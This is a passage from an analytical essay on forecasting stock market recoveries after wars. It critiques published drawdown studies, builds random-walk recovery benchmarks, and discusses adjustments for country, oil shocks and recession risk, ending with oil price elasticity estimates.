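Careful researchers can overlook unfinished cases too. Chen (2026), in *Multiplicative Contractions, Additive Recoveries*, examines 73 falls of at least 5% from a record high in the S&P 500 since 1950 and reports that none was unfinished when the data ended on 28 March 2026. But the index had closed 5.1% below its January record the week before, according to Reuters' *Energy crisis pulls stocks 5% below January high* (2026), and did not regain that record until April. One missing case among 74 hardly affects Chen's results. Leaving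 out an unfinished case can matter more, as with the Nikkei's fall from its 1989 peak. Chen treats the index as still unrecovered in 2026, although it passed that peak in February 2024, after 34 years. A list of completed Japanese recoveries drawn up in 2023 would have left out this one, the longest.

### The fall so far and the eventual low

If stocks are down 6% two weeks into a war, they may still fall further. Of the seven episodes in Smith's table that passed 5%, four went on to lose more than 10%, passing through 6% on the way. The other three, Cuba, Tet and Ukraine, had drawdowns of about 6%, and by his figures two of them recovered within 30 days. But a drawdown is measured at the eventual low, so estimating the chance of recovery from those three alone assumes that the fall is already over.

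The Reuters analysis covers the 60 occasions since 1957 when the S&P 500 first fell 5% below a record high. In 22 of them the fall reached 10% before the index set a new record, and in about ten it reached 20%. A new high took 37 trading sessions on average when the fall stayed below 10%, and 448 when it didn't. An investor can't know at the first 5% fall which group it will belong to, and the average across both is nearly 190 sessions. That average is a poor forecast of any single case, but it is about five times what an investor would expect by assuming the fall will stay below 10%. The proportion of falls that went on to reach 10% seems reliable, since it is 37% in the Reuters count and 36% in Chen's.

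Chen also estimates how depth affects the hazard rate, which is the probability that an index that has not yet recovered will do so in the next period. Each additional 10 percentage points of drawdown cuts this rate by about 75%. If an index that had fallen 7% had a 4% chance of recovering on any given day, one that had fallen 17% would have a 1% chance. Over 21 trading days, their chances of recovering would be 58% and 19%. But Chen measures time from the low and uses the final depth, and a forecaster knows neither until later. The fastest-looking recovery figure from 2026 is also counted from the low. Chase's *Why are stocks at record highs with no Iran resolution?* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 returned to its pre-war level in 11 trading sessions after falling about 9%, but nobody could have known on the first of those sessions that the fall had ended.

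The remedy is to select past episodes by what an observer could have seen at the time. If an index is now 6% below its pre-war level, the forecaster finds the first day in each past war when the index closed at least that far below its own pre-war level. This excludes episodes that never fell that far but keeps those that later fell much further. The forecaster then counts how many of the selected episodes regained the pre-war level within, say, 21 trading days of that first close.

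Smith's table gives only the first day's move, the low and the recovery, which isn't enough for this calculation. Korea is an exception because the index lost 5.4% on the first day, so a forecaster using a 5% threshold would have started counting right away, with 81 days still to wait. Kuwait began with a fall of only 1.1%, so the count would have started later. The calculation needs daily prices, which are easy to get for the S&P 500.

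A forecast made before stocks have moved has to allow for both large and small falls:

chance of recovery = P(large fall) × 29% + P(small fall) × 79%

The two percentages are the shares of Smith's seven large falls and nineteen other episodes that recovered within 30 days. Large falls made up 27% of his list, and using that figure as the chance of a large fall gives the overall recovery rate of 65%. If a forecaster thinks this war has a 50% chance of causing a fall of 5% or more, the probability of recovery within 30 days drops to 54%.

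### Ordinary pullbacks

Stocks fall by 5% quite often without a war, so it's worth asking whether recoveries from war are slower than other recoveries. Guggenheim Investments' *Putting Pullbacks in Perspective* (2025) gives averages for all declines in the S&P 500 since 1945:

| Size of decline | Number | Months to the low | Months from low to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10% | 90 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
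| 10–20% | 29 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 20–40% | 10 | 10.5 | 14.0 |
| Over 40% | 3 | 22.8 | 58.0 |

The investment firm Invesco reports recovery times for the Dow of three months after a decline of 5–10% and eight months after one of 10–20%, about twice as long as Guggenheim Investments' figures. This is probably because Invesco counts from the peak. Adding the months of decline to Guggenheim's figures raises them to 2.5 and 8 months. The number of declines also depends on definitions. Chen finds only 47 declines of 5–10%, roughly half as many, probably because Chen's method requires a new record high before another episode can begin, so several dips within one long decline count once.

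Smith also counts his war episodes from the start of the fall, so they are comparable with the totals of 2.5 and 8 months for ordinary pullbacks. His three falls of 5–10% took an average of 35 days to recover, and his four falls of 10–20% took an average of 152 days, or five months. Stocks therefore seem to fall and recover faster in wars than in ordinary pullbacks of the same depth.

Most of that advantage may arise because pullbacks are measured from a record high, while war-related falls are measured from the last close before the event, which is often lower. If an index is already 4% below its record when a war starts and then falls another 6%, it has to make up only the 6% to count as recovered from the war, but almost 10% to count as recovered from the pullback. Seven cases are also far too few to show that markets recover differently from wars. The evidence gives no reason to expect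 a war-related fall to recover more slowly than any other fall of its size, as long as the war doesn't bring on a recession or a lasting oil shortage.

Returns after a pullback are somewhat better than usual. Schaeffer's Investment Research (2025) found that after each 5% fall from a record high since 1950, the S&P 500 rose over the next 30 days in 74% of cases and returned 1.9% on average, compared with 62% and 0.75% in a typical month. Reuters found a similar pattern, with the index lower a month later in 14 of 59 cases. The evidence for a difference in average returns is not very strong. Monthly returns commonly vary by 4 or 5 points around their mean, so an average of about 60 of them has a standard error of around 0.6 points, and the extra 1.15 points is a little under two standard errors.

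### Randomly chosen dates

Stocks have risen less often in the month after a geopolitical shock than in a typical month. They were higher 30 days later in 11 of the 25 shocks (44%) on Stovall's list, which Kiplinger reported. If the true chance of a rise were 62%, as in a typical month, 11 or fewer rises in 25 would occur only about one time in twenty.

For recovery times, the natural comparison is the chance that an index regains its starting level within a month of a date picked at random. Probability theory supplies an answer for a random walk, in which each day's move is independent of the last and equally likely to be up or down. Godrèche and Luck (2025), in *On the first positive position of a random walker*, set out the result, which goes back to the mathematician Erik Sparre Andersen. The chance that the walk stays below its starting point for n steps in a row is

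(2n)! ÷ (2ⁿ × n!)², or approximately 1 ÷ √(πn)

The probability that an index has closed below its starting level every day is 50% after one day, 37.5% after two and about 12% after 21. These figures don't depend on the typical size of the daily moves or on how often extreme ones occur. So even without an upward trend, an index would close at or above its starting level at least once within 21 trading days about 88% of the time.

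Smith's 65% (17 recoveries out of 26) is well below 88%. If the true chance of recovery were 88%, only about three such lists in a thousand would have 17 or fewer recoveries. His count ignores initial rises, but this makes no difference because all six episodes that began with one had recovered within 30 days. The gap might be smaller on a list chosen by a fixed rule.

Markets usually recover within a month of a geopolitical shock, but they would do so after almost any date, and shocks have made it less likely. Average recovery times need a baseline too. LPL Financial's *Why Market Pullbacks in 2025 Have Been Shallow and Short* (2025) puts the average length of S&P 500 drawdowns at a little over 3.5 days between April and November 2025, and at more than 15 days in 2020–2024. When every small dip counts as a drawdown, the average is bound to be short.

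### A benchmark for an index that has already fallen

The random walk can also give the chance of recovery from a particular fall. The calculation uses logarithms, because percentage losses and gains are not symmetrical: a 6% fall requires a 6.4% rise to undo it. Let d be the log loss, which for a 6% fall is −ln(0.94) = 0.0619. Let s be the daily volatility, meaning the standard deviation of daily log returns, and T the number of trading days left. If there is no drift, so that the log price is equally likely to go up or down, then

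chance of regaining the starting level = 2 × (1 − Φ(d ÷ (s√T)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The formula follows from a symmetry argument called the reflection principle. Any path that ends above the starting level must first have touched it. Once a path touches that level, it is equally likely to end above or below it, so the chance of touching the level is twice the chance of ending above it. After T days the log price has a standard deviation of s√T, so the chance of ending above the level is 1 − Φ(d ÷ (s√T)).

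If annual volatility is 20% and a year has 252 trading days, s is 0.20 ÷ √252 = 0.0126. Over 21 trading days, s√T is 0.0577 and d ÷ (s√T) is 1.07. Φ(1.07) is about 0.858, so the chance of recovery is 2 × (1 − 0.858), or 28%. The chance rises to 54% over three months and 76% over a year.

| Fall so far | 15% annual volatility | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 48% | 60% | 73% |
| 6% | 15% | 28% | 47% |
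| 10% | 1% | 7% | 22% |

*Chance of regaining the starting level within 21 trading days, with no drift*

Higher volatility raises the chance of a quick recovery and the chance of a further fall by the same amount. At 20% volatility, an index that is down 6% has a 28% chance of a quick recovery and a 28% chance of falling another 6%. At 30% volatility, both chances are 47%.

The formula gives the probability that the price reaches the starting level at any moment, but recovery requires a close at or above that level. An index can reach the level at noon and fall below it by the close, so the formula overstates the chance of recovery. A standard correction adds 0.58 × s to d, which lowers the probability from 28% to about 23%.

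Drift pushes the other way. If the log price rises by an average of m a day, the formula becomes

1 − Φ((d − mT) ÷ (s√T)) + e^(2md ÷ s²) × (1 − Φ((d + mT) ÷ (s√T)))

Average log growth of 6% a year raises the chance of recovery from 28% to 31% over 21 trading days, and from 76% to 82% over a year. With both corrections, the one-month figure is about 26%. Assumptions about a rebound affect the estimate more than the long-term trend does. If the index's expected gain in the month after a pullback is 1.9%, as figures from Schaeffer's Investment Research suggest, the uncorrected 28% becomes 39%. Because that rebound is so uncertain, a forecaster might reasonably assume only part of that gain.

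Volatility isn't constant either. It tends to jump when prices fall and subside as they recover. If its path is known in advance, one can replace s√T with the square root of the sum of the daily variances. With volatility at 30% for all 21 days, the chance of recovering from a 6% fall is 47%. If volatility drops to 15% after ten days, the chance is 36%. Using a crisis level of volatility in the simple formula therefore overstates the chance of recovery, especially over long periods.

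Chen's simulations are also evidence against constant volatility. In the real S&P 500, the median recovery took 1.35 times as long as the fall before it. Chen simulated 1,000 histories of the same length with constant volatility, and the typical ratio was 1.00. Only about 1% of them exceeded the real ratio. The typical ratio was 1.43 in a model where volatility varies and tends to rise as prices fall, and 1.17 in one that switches between calm and turbulent periods. Chen could not reject either model, but the first would have been hard to reject with any data, because its ratios ranged from 0.31 to 5.75 and Chen had to discard more than half of its simulated histories. Jensen and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in the Dow. In their fitted curves, the most common wait was about 13 trading days for a 5% gain and 8 for a 5% loss, whereas the two would be equal in a random walk without drift.

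### Weighing the benchmark against the count

The formula's 28% is almost the same as the two in seven from Smith's table, but only by coincidence. Smith's count starts on the day of the event and includes the time spent falling, while the formula starts with the index already down 6% and allows another 21 trading days for recovery. To make the two comparable, the forecaster has to count from the day the index was first down 6% in each past war.

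Suppose this has been done, and the index recovered within 21 trading days in four of eight past wars. That is 50%, against a corrected benchmark of 26%. One way to combine them is to treat the benchmark as though it were worth k additional episodes:

(recoveries + k × benchmark) ÷ (episodes + k)

With k = 10, this gives (4 + 2.6) ÷ 18, or 37%. With k = 5 it gives 41%, and with k = 20 it gives 33%. Quadrupling k from 5 to 20 therefore lowers the forecast by only eight points, while one more or one fewer recovery among the eight wars would move the raw recovery rate by more than twelve. With eighty wars and the same 50% recovery rate, the record would outweigh the benchmark, and k would hardly matter.

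The choice of k is a judgement, but ordinary pullbacks can inform it. A forecaster can apply the formula to each of the 60 or so times since 1957 that the S&P 500 first fell 5% below a record, using the volatility known on that day. The forecaster can then check how often the index recovered when the formula gave a probability of about 20%, 30% or 40%. If the frequencies match those probabilities, a large k is justified. If the index recovered more often than the formula implied, the forecaster should raise the benchmark before giving any weight to the handful of wars.

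## Adjusting for the country, the oil supply and the economy

The counts so far come almost entirely from the S&P 500, and mostly from wars fought far from the United States. They need adjusting if the forecast is for another country's index, if the war threatens the oil supply, or if the economy is already weak. The evidence on countries covers dozens of conflicts, but the evidence on oil comes from only three or four useful cases. The best-known figures on recessions depend heavily on hindsight.

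### Wars at home and abroad

An April 2025 IMF study by Cai, Cristea, Fendoglu and six colleagues estimated that monthly stock returns fall by 1 percentage point across countries when a major geopolitical event occurs. The fall is 2.5 points in emerging markets, and 5 points there if the event is an international military conflict. The study used a version of Caldara and Iacoviello's newspaper index that counts only articles naming a given country or one of its main cities. It classed an event as major if the country's index was at least two standard deviations above its average. There were about 450 such events between 1985 and 2024, of which roughly 75 were international military conflicts. The others included terrorist attacks, domestic unrest, diplomatic disputes and trade restrictions.

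The researchers then compared the monthly returns of more than 60,000 companies in 20 advanced and 20 emerging economies, adjusting for each company's usual return and the state of the economy. The average monthly return was about 0.6%, so a drop of 1 percentage point would turn an average month into a loss of about 0.4%, and a drop of 5 points would turn it into a loss of about 4.4%.

The 5-point average covers conflicts ranging from mild border disputes to full-scale wars, so it is probably too large for a skirmish and far too small for an invasion. About a third of the effect in emerging markets came from currencies falling against the dollar, so the expected loss for an index measured in local currency is nearer 3.3 points.

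Military conflicts had a much smaller effect in advanced economies. Cai and colleagues suggest this may be because none of these countries fought on its own soil during the period. If so, the small effect has more to do with distance from the fighting than with wealth, and it can't be assumed to hold for a rich country that has just been invaded.

Stocks also do worse in countries that trade with the combatants. When a country's main trading partner was involved in a major event of any kind, its companies' monthly returns were about 1 percentage point lower, and up to 2.5 points lower if the event was a military conflict. A week after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, companies elsewhere with a subsidiary in either country had lost an extra 2.5 points on average. Energy and defence companies generally gained, and stocks in countries that export commodities have often risen after major global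 events. The Iran war fits this pattern, as the IMF found in April 2026 that emerging markets had reacted most, especially those that import commodities. Global share prices had fallen 8% since February, according to Reuters' *IMF warns Middle East war driving up financial stability risks* (2026).

Cai and colleagues estimated a separate model of national stock indices, interest rates, inflation and oil prices to see how long the effects last. A global shock lowered stock prices by about 1% for roughly three months. A shock specific to one country lowered them by only 0.3%, but the effect lasted at least two years. The most severe country-specific shocks lowered them by around 2%, and this effect also persisted.

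The two-year figure is less certain than it sounds, because the researchers call an effect statistically significant if its 68% interval excludes zero. Most studies use a 90% or 95% interval. If there were no true effect, a 68% interval would still exclude zero about a third of the time. The one-month estimates from individual companies are significant at the stricter 10% level, so forecasters can rely on them more.

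The random-walk formula shows roughly how these differences affect recovery. With annual volatility of 20%, an index that has fallen 1% has an 86% chance of regaining its starting level within 21 trading days, while one that has fallen 5% has a 37% chance. Emerging markets are usually more volatile, and at 30% volatility the chance of recovering from a 5% fall rises to 55%, still well below 86%. A recovery rate based on American stocks will therefore usually be too high for a country at war.

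### Markets that closed

The Russian stock market started to fall after the media reported on 30 October 2021 that troops were moving near the Ukrainian border. On 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, it fell 33%. The Moscow exchange then closed until 24 March, when investors could trade shares in only some of the large companies and could not bet on falling prices. Ukraine's exchange stayed shut until 8 August.

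The drawdown from the invasion was at least 33%, but foreign investors fared worse. Many funds copy indices from MSCI and FTSE Russell. Elbahrawy and Carson (2022) reported that FTSE Russell decided to delete Russian shares at a value of zero on 7 March, and that the London exchange suspended trading in certificates representing the shares of 28 Russian companies. MSCI (2022) removed Russian shares two days later at a price it called "effectively zero". A fund tracking MSCI's emerging-markets index therefore recorded a total loss on them, although someone in Moscow could still sell some of the same shares two weeks later.

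A closed market should stay in the survival curve as an episode that has not recovered. When the war caused the closure, the market's chances of recovering are much worse than those of markets that are still open.

Exchange closures also leave most countries without a proper series of daily prices for the start of the First World War, which may have been the largest geopolitical shock of the century. By 1 August 1914 almost every exchange in the world had shut, apart from those in Spain, Japan and a few minor countries, according to Global Financial Data's *The Nazis and the Stock Markets*. Officials feared that investors in the warring countries would all sell at once and take their money home.

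Some stock markets never recovered. Investment Officer, reporting on a database of returns since 1900, lists total losses in Russia in 1917 and again in 2022, and in China in 1949. In 1900, Russia's stock market was just behind Germany's in size, according to MoneyWeek's *Why optimistic investors will triumph over doom and gloom*, so investors then had little reason to consider it marginal.

Lists based on the S&P 500 contain no such losses because the American market survived. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices for 39 markets going back to the 1920s. American shares gained 4.3% a year after inflation, excluding dividends, between 1921 and 1996, the most of any country. The median for the others was 0.8%. A market recovers from a 20% loss in a little over five years at 4.3% a year, and in 28 years at 0.8%.

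NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997) summarises an earlier version of the research, which estimated how much failed markets affect the return of a worldwide index. The index gained 5.35% a year when it counted each market only since its last interruption, and 4.74% when it included the markets that failed, assuming each lost half its value. Over 74 years, $1 would grow to $47 at the first rate and $31 at the second. The assumed 50% loss is too small for markets like those of Russia and China, where investors lost everything.

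Failed markets had fallen by an average of 27% in the year before they closed, compared with 16% for markets that closed and later recovered. A steep fall before a closure is some warning that the market may not recover, but the two averages are too close to show reliably whether a particular market will.

More recent work suggests a smaller American advantage, at least among developed countries. A study by Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty, as summarised by CXO Advisory, covers 39 developed markets between 1841 and 2019 and includes dividends and interruptions to trading. The compound return after inflation was about 4.5% a year for all the countries together and about 6.2% for the United States (0.37% and 0.50% a month).

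Survivorship bias hardly affects a one-month forecast, because a market's long-term growth adds so little in 21 trading days. It matters more for the claim that stocks "always" recover from wars within a few years. For a country that might lose the war or face sanctions on its financial system, the forecaster should separately estimate the chance that its stock market will close. A 3% chance of losing everything lowers the expected return by about 3 percentage points but barely changes the median, so a forecast of the typical outcome would not show this risk.

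### Oil, inflation and interest rates

A lasting oil shortage harms stocks partly through inflation. More expensive fuel raises consumer prices and leaves households with less to spend on other things. If the central bank then raises interest rates to contain inflation, borrowing costs more and the economy slows further. Investors can also earn more on bonds, so they demand a higher return on shares.

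The company in the earlier example earns $5 a share, and each share is worth $100 when investors demand a 5% return. If an oil shock permanently cuts its profits by 5%, the share falls to $95. If interest rates also rise in response to inflation, and investors demand 6% as a result, the share falls to about $79, with most of the loss coming from the higher rates.

Data since 1900 support the general link between the economy and stock returns. In *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026) sorted the years by inflation and economic growth. Real stock returns averaged −4.7% in years of high inflation and low growth, and 15.3% in years of low inflation and high growth. These are returns in the same year, so they show how stocks do when inflation rises but don't help predict that it will. The researchers also found no relationship between an index of geopolitical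 threats and world stock returns a month or a year later. But they count the two world wars and the oil shock of 1973–74 among the six worst episodes for large stock markets. They write that geopolitics set off the 1973–74 crash, but that it "played out as an economic crisis".

Bogdanova identifies three wars since 1945 that brought oil shocks. The table combines Smith's figures for later returns on the S&P 500 with Goldman Sachs's figures for US inflation shortly before each war.

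| War | Inflation beforehand | After 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yom Kippur War, October 1973 | 7.4% | −3.9% | −10.7% | −15.3% | −43.2% |
| Invasion of Kuwait, August 1990 | 4.4% | −8.2% | −13.5% | −2.1% | +10.1% |
| Ukraine, February 2022 | 6.8% | +1.8% | −10.9% | −2.2% | −6.9% |

The Arab oil embargo of 1973 lasted five months, but its effects lasted much longer. The American economy depended more on imported oil than it does now, and inflation was already high. A long recession followed, and inflation took many years to bring fully under control.

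The 1990 shock was as bad for stocks during the first three months and much milder after that. Oil was back at its pre-invasion price by January 1991, which removed most of the pressure on inflation. Stocks were 10% higher a year after the invasion, even though the United States was in recession for most of the first eight months.

Russian oil kept flowing in 2022, which Bogdanova thinks is one reason American stocks fell less than in the earlier shocks. She also thinks the danger to growth and profits was greater in Europe. But her figure of 7.4% for the fall covers only the first decline. The index was back at its starting level after 27 trading days, then fell again as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates. With inflation at 6.8% before the invasion, the Fed would almost certainly have raised rates anyway, and it's impossible to say how much of the second fall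 was due to the war.

Stocks also regained their pre-war level within days in October 1973, before the embargo. So in two of these three oil shocks, stocks recovered quickly and then fell much further. The oil supply may therefore matter little for whether stocks touch their old level within six weeks, but a great deal for where they are after three months.

### Goldman Sachs's four shocks

Two weeks into the Iran war, Goldman Sachs reviewed four severe oil shocks, adding the Iranian Revolution of 1979 to the three wars. Cingari (2026), in *Could The Iran War Trigger An S&P 500 Bear Market?*, gives the results:

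| Oil shock | Rise in oil price | S&P 500 while oil rose | S&P 500, peak to trough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab embargo, 1973–74 | 265% | −21% | −44% |
| Iranian Revolution, 1979–80 | 166% | +6% | −17% |
| Invasion of Kuwait, 1990 | 172% | −17% | −20% |
| Ukraine, 2021–22 | 85% | −8% | −25% |

The median fall from peak to trough was 23%, several times the average drawdown on the brokers' lists of wars. Part of the difference arises because Goldman measured from the highest price around each episode, not from the last price before the war. This makes the fall for Kuwait 20%, compared with 16.9% on Smith's list. Goldman's figure for Ukraine is 25% instead of about 7%, mainly because Goldman kept following the index after its first recovery.

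Large falls also happen without oil shocks. Bogdanova notes that the S&P 500 has fallen by at least 10% at some point in more than half of the years since 1980. Falls of 20% are rarer, and Guggenheim counts 13 since 1945. At that rate, a randomly chosen two-year window has about a 28% chance of including the start of one. Three of Goldman's four shocks came with a fall of about 20% or more. By chance alone, at least three of four windows would include such a fall about 7% of the time. The four cases therefore suggest that oil shocks make large falls more likely, but they don't prove it.

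They are even less useful for showing which oil shocks are the most dangerous. Stocks fell least in 1979–80, when inflation started at 9.3%, although they should have fallen most if high starting inflation made the damage worse. Cingari's explanation is that the Fed at first kept policy loose, which supported stocks, and that investors took the losses when it tightened in 1981. That is plausible, but across the four shocks the correlation between starting inflation and the size of the fall is only 0.03. The correlation between the rise in oil and the size of the fall is 0.68, but it depends entirely on 1973. In the other three shocks, the smallest rise in oil went with the largest fall in stocks.

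Goldman kept its year-end target of 7,600 for the S&P 500 rather than forecasting a repeat, partly because it expected oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz to resume within weeks and artificial intelligence to keep raising profits. It estimated that the index would fall about 7%, to 6,300, if growth worsened moderately, and about 20%, to 5,400, in a severe case in which the strait was disrupted for 60 days and oil averaged $145 a barrel in March.

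The two adverse cases differ mainly in how investors value profits. Goldman assumed that the index would trade at 19 times annual profits in the moderate case and 16 times in the severe one. Dividing the index levels of 6,300 and 5,400 by those multiples gives nearly the same profits, about $332 and $338. A forecaster adjusting for an oil shock therefore has to consider what would make investors pay less for the same profits. Higher interest rates are an obvious candidate.

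US inflation was 2.7% when the Iran war started, a better position than before the other four shocks, when it averaged 7%. The IMF found that, because of the war, investors in several economies expected annual inflation to be between 0.3 and 0.8 points higher on average for two years. Investors also came to expect higher interest rates, and in some countries they switched from expecting cuts to expecting increases. The IMF advised central banks whose policy was already about right to consider waiting for a clearer picture. Stocks recovered quickly, but the evidence from 1973 and 2022 suggests that this did not rule out a later fall.

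### The recession split

Smith considers recession the most important influence on how stocks perform after a shock. In his second table, stocks lost an average of 9.8% in the 12 months after 14 events that he labels as near a recession, and gained an average of 9.8% after 26 others.

Many of these events are not geopolitical. The 14 near a recession include the bankruptcies of the Penn Central railway and the bank Lehman Brothers, the collapse of Bear Stearns and the resignation of President Nixon. A bank failure in a financial crisis may be a sign of the recession itself, so it is not evidence of how recessions change the effect of wars. Without these four and the shooting of President Reagan, the remaining nine average −11.4%, so the five excluded events do not explain the result.

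A bigger problem is that the 14 events come from only eight recessions. The Hungarian uprising and the Suez crisis were six days apart, so their 12-month returns (−11.7% and −11.6%) are practically the same observation. The same is true of the Yom Kippur War and the embargo that followed ten days later. Averaging the events within each recession, then across the eight recessions, gives −5.7%, with a standard error of about 7 points. This is 15.5 points below the +9.8% for the other events, a gap of about two standard errors. That is reasonable evidence that returns differ between the two groups, although the size of the difference is poorly estimated.

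The labels also use information that investors didn't have at the time. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when US recessions begin and end. It announced on 26 November 2001 that one had begun in March, and on 1 December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements*. The country was therefore already in a recession that the committee hadn't yet declared when the attacks of September 2001 happened and when Lehman Brothers failed. The committee announced the end of the short 1980 recession on 8 July 1981, the same month that the next one began, as an archived NBER page shows. Before 1979 it made no formal announcements.

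Investors can watch unemployment and company profits without waiting for the committee, and many suspected a recession well before December 2008. But eight of Smith's 14 events took place before the associated recession had started, so investors would have needed a forecast to label them correctly on the day. The Hungarian uprising came ten months before a recession, and the bombing of the American destroyer USS Cole in October 2000 came five months before one.

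The bad returns are concentrated in those eight events:

| Timing of the event | Events | Average return after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| During a recession | 6 | −4.4% |
| Before a recession that began within ten months | 8 | −13.9% |
| All others | 26 | +9.8% |

An investor who knew whether the economy was currently in recession, but could not see ahead, could not tell the last two groups apart. Together they averaged +4.3%, so the gap between recession and no recession would be less than 9 points instead of nearly 20. Only two of the six events during a recession were geopolitical shocks. Stocks were up 10.1% a year after the invasion of Kuwait and down 18.4% a year after the attacks of September 2001.

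Smith mostly counts an event as near a recession when the recession came after it. He includes events that came ten months before a recession, but not North Korea's invasion of the South, which came eight months after the recession of 1948–49 ended. This makes sense for explaining past returns, since stocks tend to fall before and during recessions. It also means that much of his split restates the fact that stocks do badly when a recession is coming.

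The January 2020 entry shows how misleading the method can be. After an American drone killed Soleimani, the S&P 500 fell 0.7% and recovered within five days, according to Smith's first table. In his second table, the index was down 23.1% three months after the killing, the worst three-month result except Lehman's. The pandemic crash explains both that fall and the index's 8.8% fall in the six months after the September 2019 strike on Saudi oil facilities.

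Correcting these two labels helps Smith's critics at three months but not at one year. Stocks had recovered from the pandemic crash a year after each event and were up 12.5% and 14.4%, so moving both events to the group away from recessions lowers the one-year average near recessions from −9.8% to −13.7%. At three months, leaving out the Soleimani entry raises the average from −5.9% to −4.5%. The split between the groups remains, but a label that counts the pandemic crash as an effect of a drone strike cannot be used to measure how war affects stocks in a weak economy.

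### How far to move the forecast

The adjustment for country has the most evidence, since the IMF's figures draw on about 75 military conflicts. A sensible starting point for the first month is a loss of 5 points for an emerging market at war, or 2.5 for a country whose main trading partner is at war. The forecaster should increase the loss for a full-scale invasion and add a separate chance that the market closes. Forecasts for American stocks during a distant war need no adjustment, since the American record already consists mainly of such wars.

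The three wars in which stocks were down more than 10% after three months are the ones people remember as oil shocks. It is fairer to test the effect of oil by grouping events according to what was known on the first day. Ten episodes in Smith's second table involved a large oil exporter or an important oil route: Suez, the Six-Day War, the Yom Kippur War, Kuwait, the 2003 Iraq war, the 2019 strike on Saudi Arabia, Soleimani's killing, Ukraine, and the fighting with Iran in 2024 and 2025. Leaving aside the pandemic's effect, three of these ten had three-month losses above 10%, compared with three of the 30 other events (the invasion of France, Pearl Harbor and Lehman Brothers).

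That suggests raising the chance of such a loss from about 10% to somewhere below 30% when a war threatens the oil supply. A gap at least this large would appear by chance about 15% of the time even if the threat made no difference, so 20% is a reasonable estimate for the first day. That estimate should rise if the disruption continues, inflation picks up and investors begin to expect higher interest rates, and fall if oil starts flowing again, as it did soon after the 2019 attack.

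A forecaster needs to estimate the probability that a shock falls near a recession, rather than simply label it as near one or not. American recessions since 1945 have lasted 10.3 months on average and expansions 64.2 months, according to the NBER. If "near a recession" means during one or in the ten months before it, a randomly chosen date has about a 27% chance of being near one. With average returns of +9.8% away from recessions and −5.7% near them, that implies an expected 12-month return of 5.6%. A 50% chance would imply 2.1%.

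A reasonable adjustment would be half of that 3.5-point reduction, because the gap between the two averages is so uncertain. In March 2026 there was little reason to make even that adjustment on the first day, since Bogdanova reported that her firm's leading indicators showed no heightened risk of recession.

The adjustments for oil and recession also overlap. The nine geopolitical events on Smith's list of events near a recession include the Yom Kippur War, the oil embargo and the invasion of Kuwait. One month after the nine events, stocks were down 2.5% on average, but without those three the average decline was 0.6%. A forecaster who has already lowered a forecast because the war may cut off oil should therefore lower it further for recession only if the economy was weakening before the war began.

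## Forecasting the oil price

Stocks are more likely to be down three months into a war if oil is still expensive then. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how far the oil price will rise and how long it will stay high. Both depend on whether the war has stopped oil from reaching buyers or has only made buyers fear that it will.

### Lost barrels and feared losses

When a war cuts off oil supplies, refiners draw down their inventories and compete for the remaining supply, which raises the price. When a war only threatens supplies, refiners and traders raise the price by buying extra oil to store, so inventories grow. Kilian, Plante and Richter draw this distinction in *What the closure of the Strait of Hormuz means*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Data on oil inventories can help a forecaster work out why the price has risen.

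A higher risk of losing oil supply can raise the price even if the loss never happens. *Geopolitical Oil Price Risk and Economic Fluctuations* (Kilian, Plante and Richter, 2024) models a world economy in which a war or revolution occasionally cuts oil production by 5%, for nine months on average. In the model, raising the probability of such a cut by 10 percentage points lifts the oil price by about 4%. Raising it by 40 points lifts the price by about 9%, so the first increases in probability have the largest effect.

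Oil price rises caused by fear of a shortage usually fade faster than those caused by an actual loss of supply, partly because the oil that people stored as a precaution becomes surplus once the danger has passed. After an actual loss, damaged wells need repairs, tankers take weeks to arrive, and refilling empty tanks adds to demand even after the fighting ends. In the Dallas Fed model, losing nearly 20% of world supply for one quarter raises the price of US crude from $60 to $98 a barrel. When shipments resume the next quarter, the price drops to $68, still 13% above its starting level.

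Many wars produce both effects. On the evening of the April 2026 ceasefire with Iran, Brent fell about 13% to about $95, compared with roughly $73 before the war, according to Axios' *Oil prices plunge following U.S.-Iran ceasefire* (2026). The price dropped by about $14 but remained about $22 above its prewar level.

But fear doesn't always fade quickly. Kilian and colleagues attribute the 1979 price rise more to anticipation of a major disruption after the Iranian Revolution than to an actual shortfall, and oil stayed expensive for years.

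### A first approximation

A rough forecast for a real shortage needs two numbers. The short-run elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their consumption when the price rises 1%. The short-run elasticity of supply is the percentage by which producers raise their output. Together, the cut in consumption and the extra output have to make up for the lost oil, so

price change (%) = supply loss (%) ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

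Suppose a war removes 5% of world oil supply, and the price elasticities are 0.10 for demand and 0.05 for supply. The price rises by 5% ÷ (0.10 + 0.05), or about 33%. At that price, buyers use 3.3% less oil and other producers pump 1.7% more, which together make up the missing 5%.

The result depends heavily on the elasticities of supply and demand, which are hard to measure because supply and demand are always changing together. Caldara, Cavallo and Iacoviello (2019), in *Oil price elasticities and oil price fluctuations*, looked at how each country's production and consumption responded when a large drop in output elsewhere moved the price. They estimated both elasticities at 0.08. Fitting these estimates to a model of the world oil market from 1985 to 2015 gave 0.14 for demand and 0.10 for supply. But Kilian, in *Understanding the Estimation of Oil Demand and Oil Supply Elasticities*,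 puts the one-month supply elasticity close to zero.

| Demand elasticity | Supply elasticity | Price rise after a 5% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 33% |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 31% |
| 0.14 | 0.10 | 21% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 50% |

In the model used by Caldara and colleagues, the monthly data rule out a worst case that combines the lowest published elasticities, 0.05 for demand and zero for supply. With that combination, a 5% loss of supply would double the price. If the supply elasticity is zero, the demand elasticity has to be about 1, and the same loss raises the price by only 5%. If the demand elasticity is 0.05, the supply elasticity has to be close to 0.5, and the price rises 9%.

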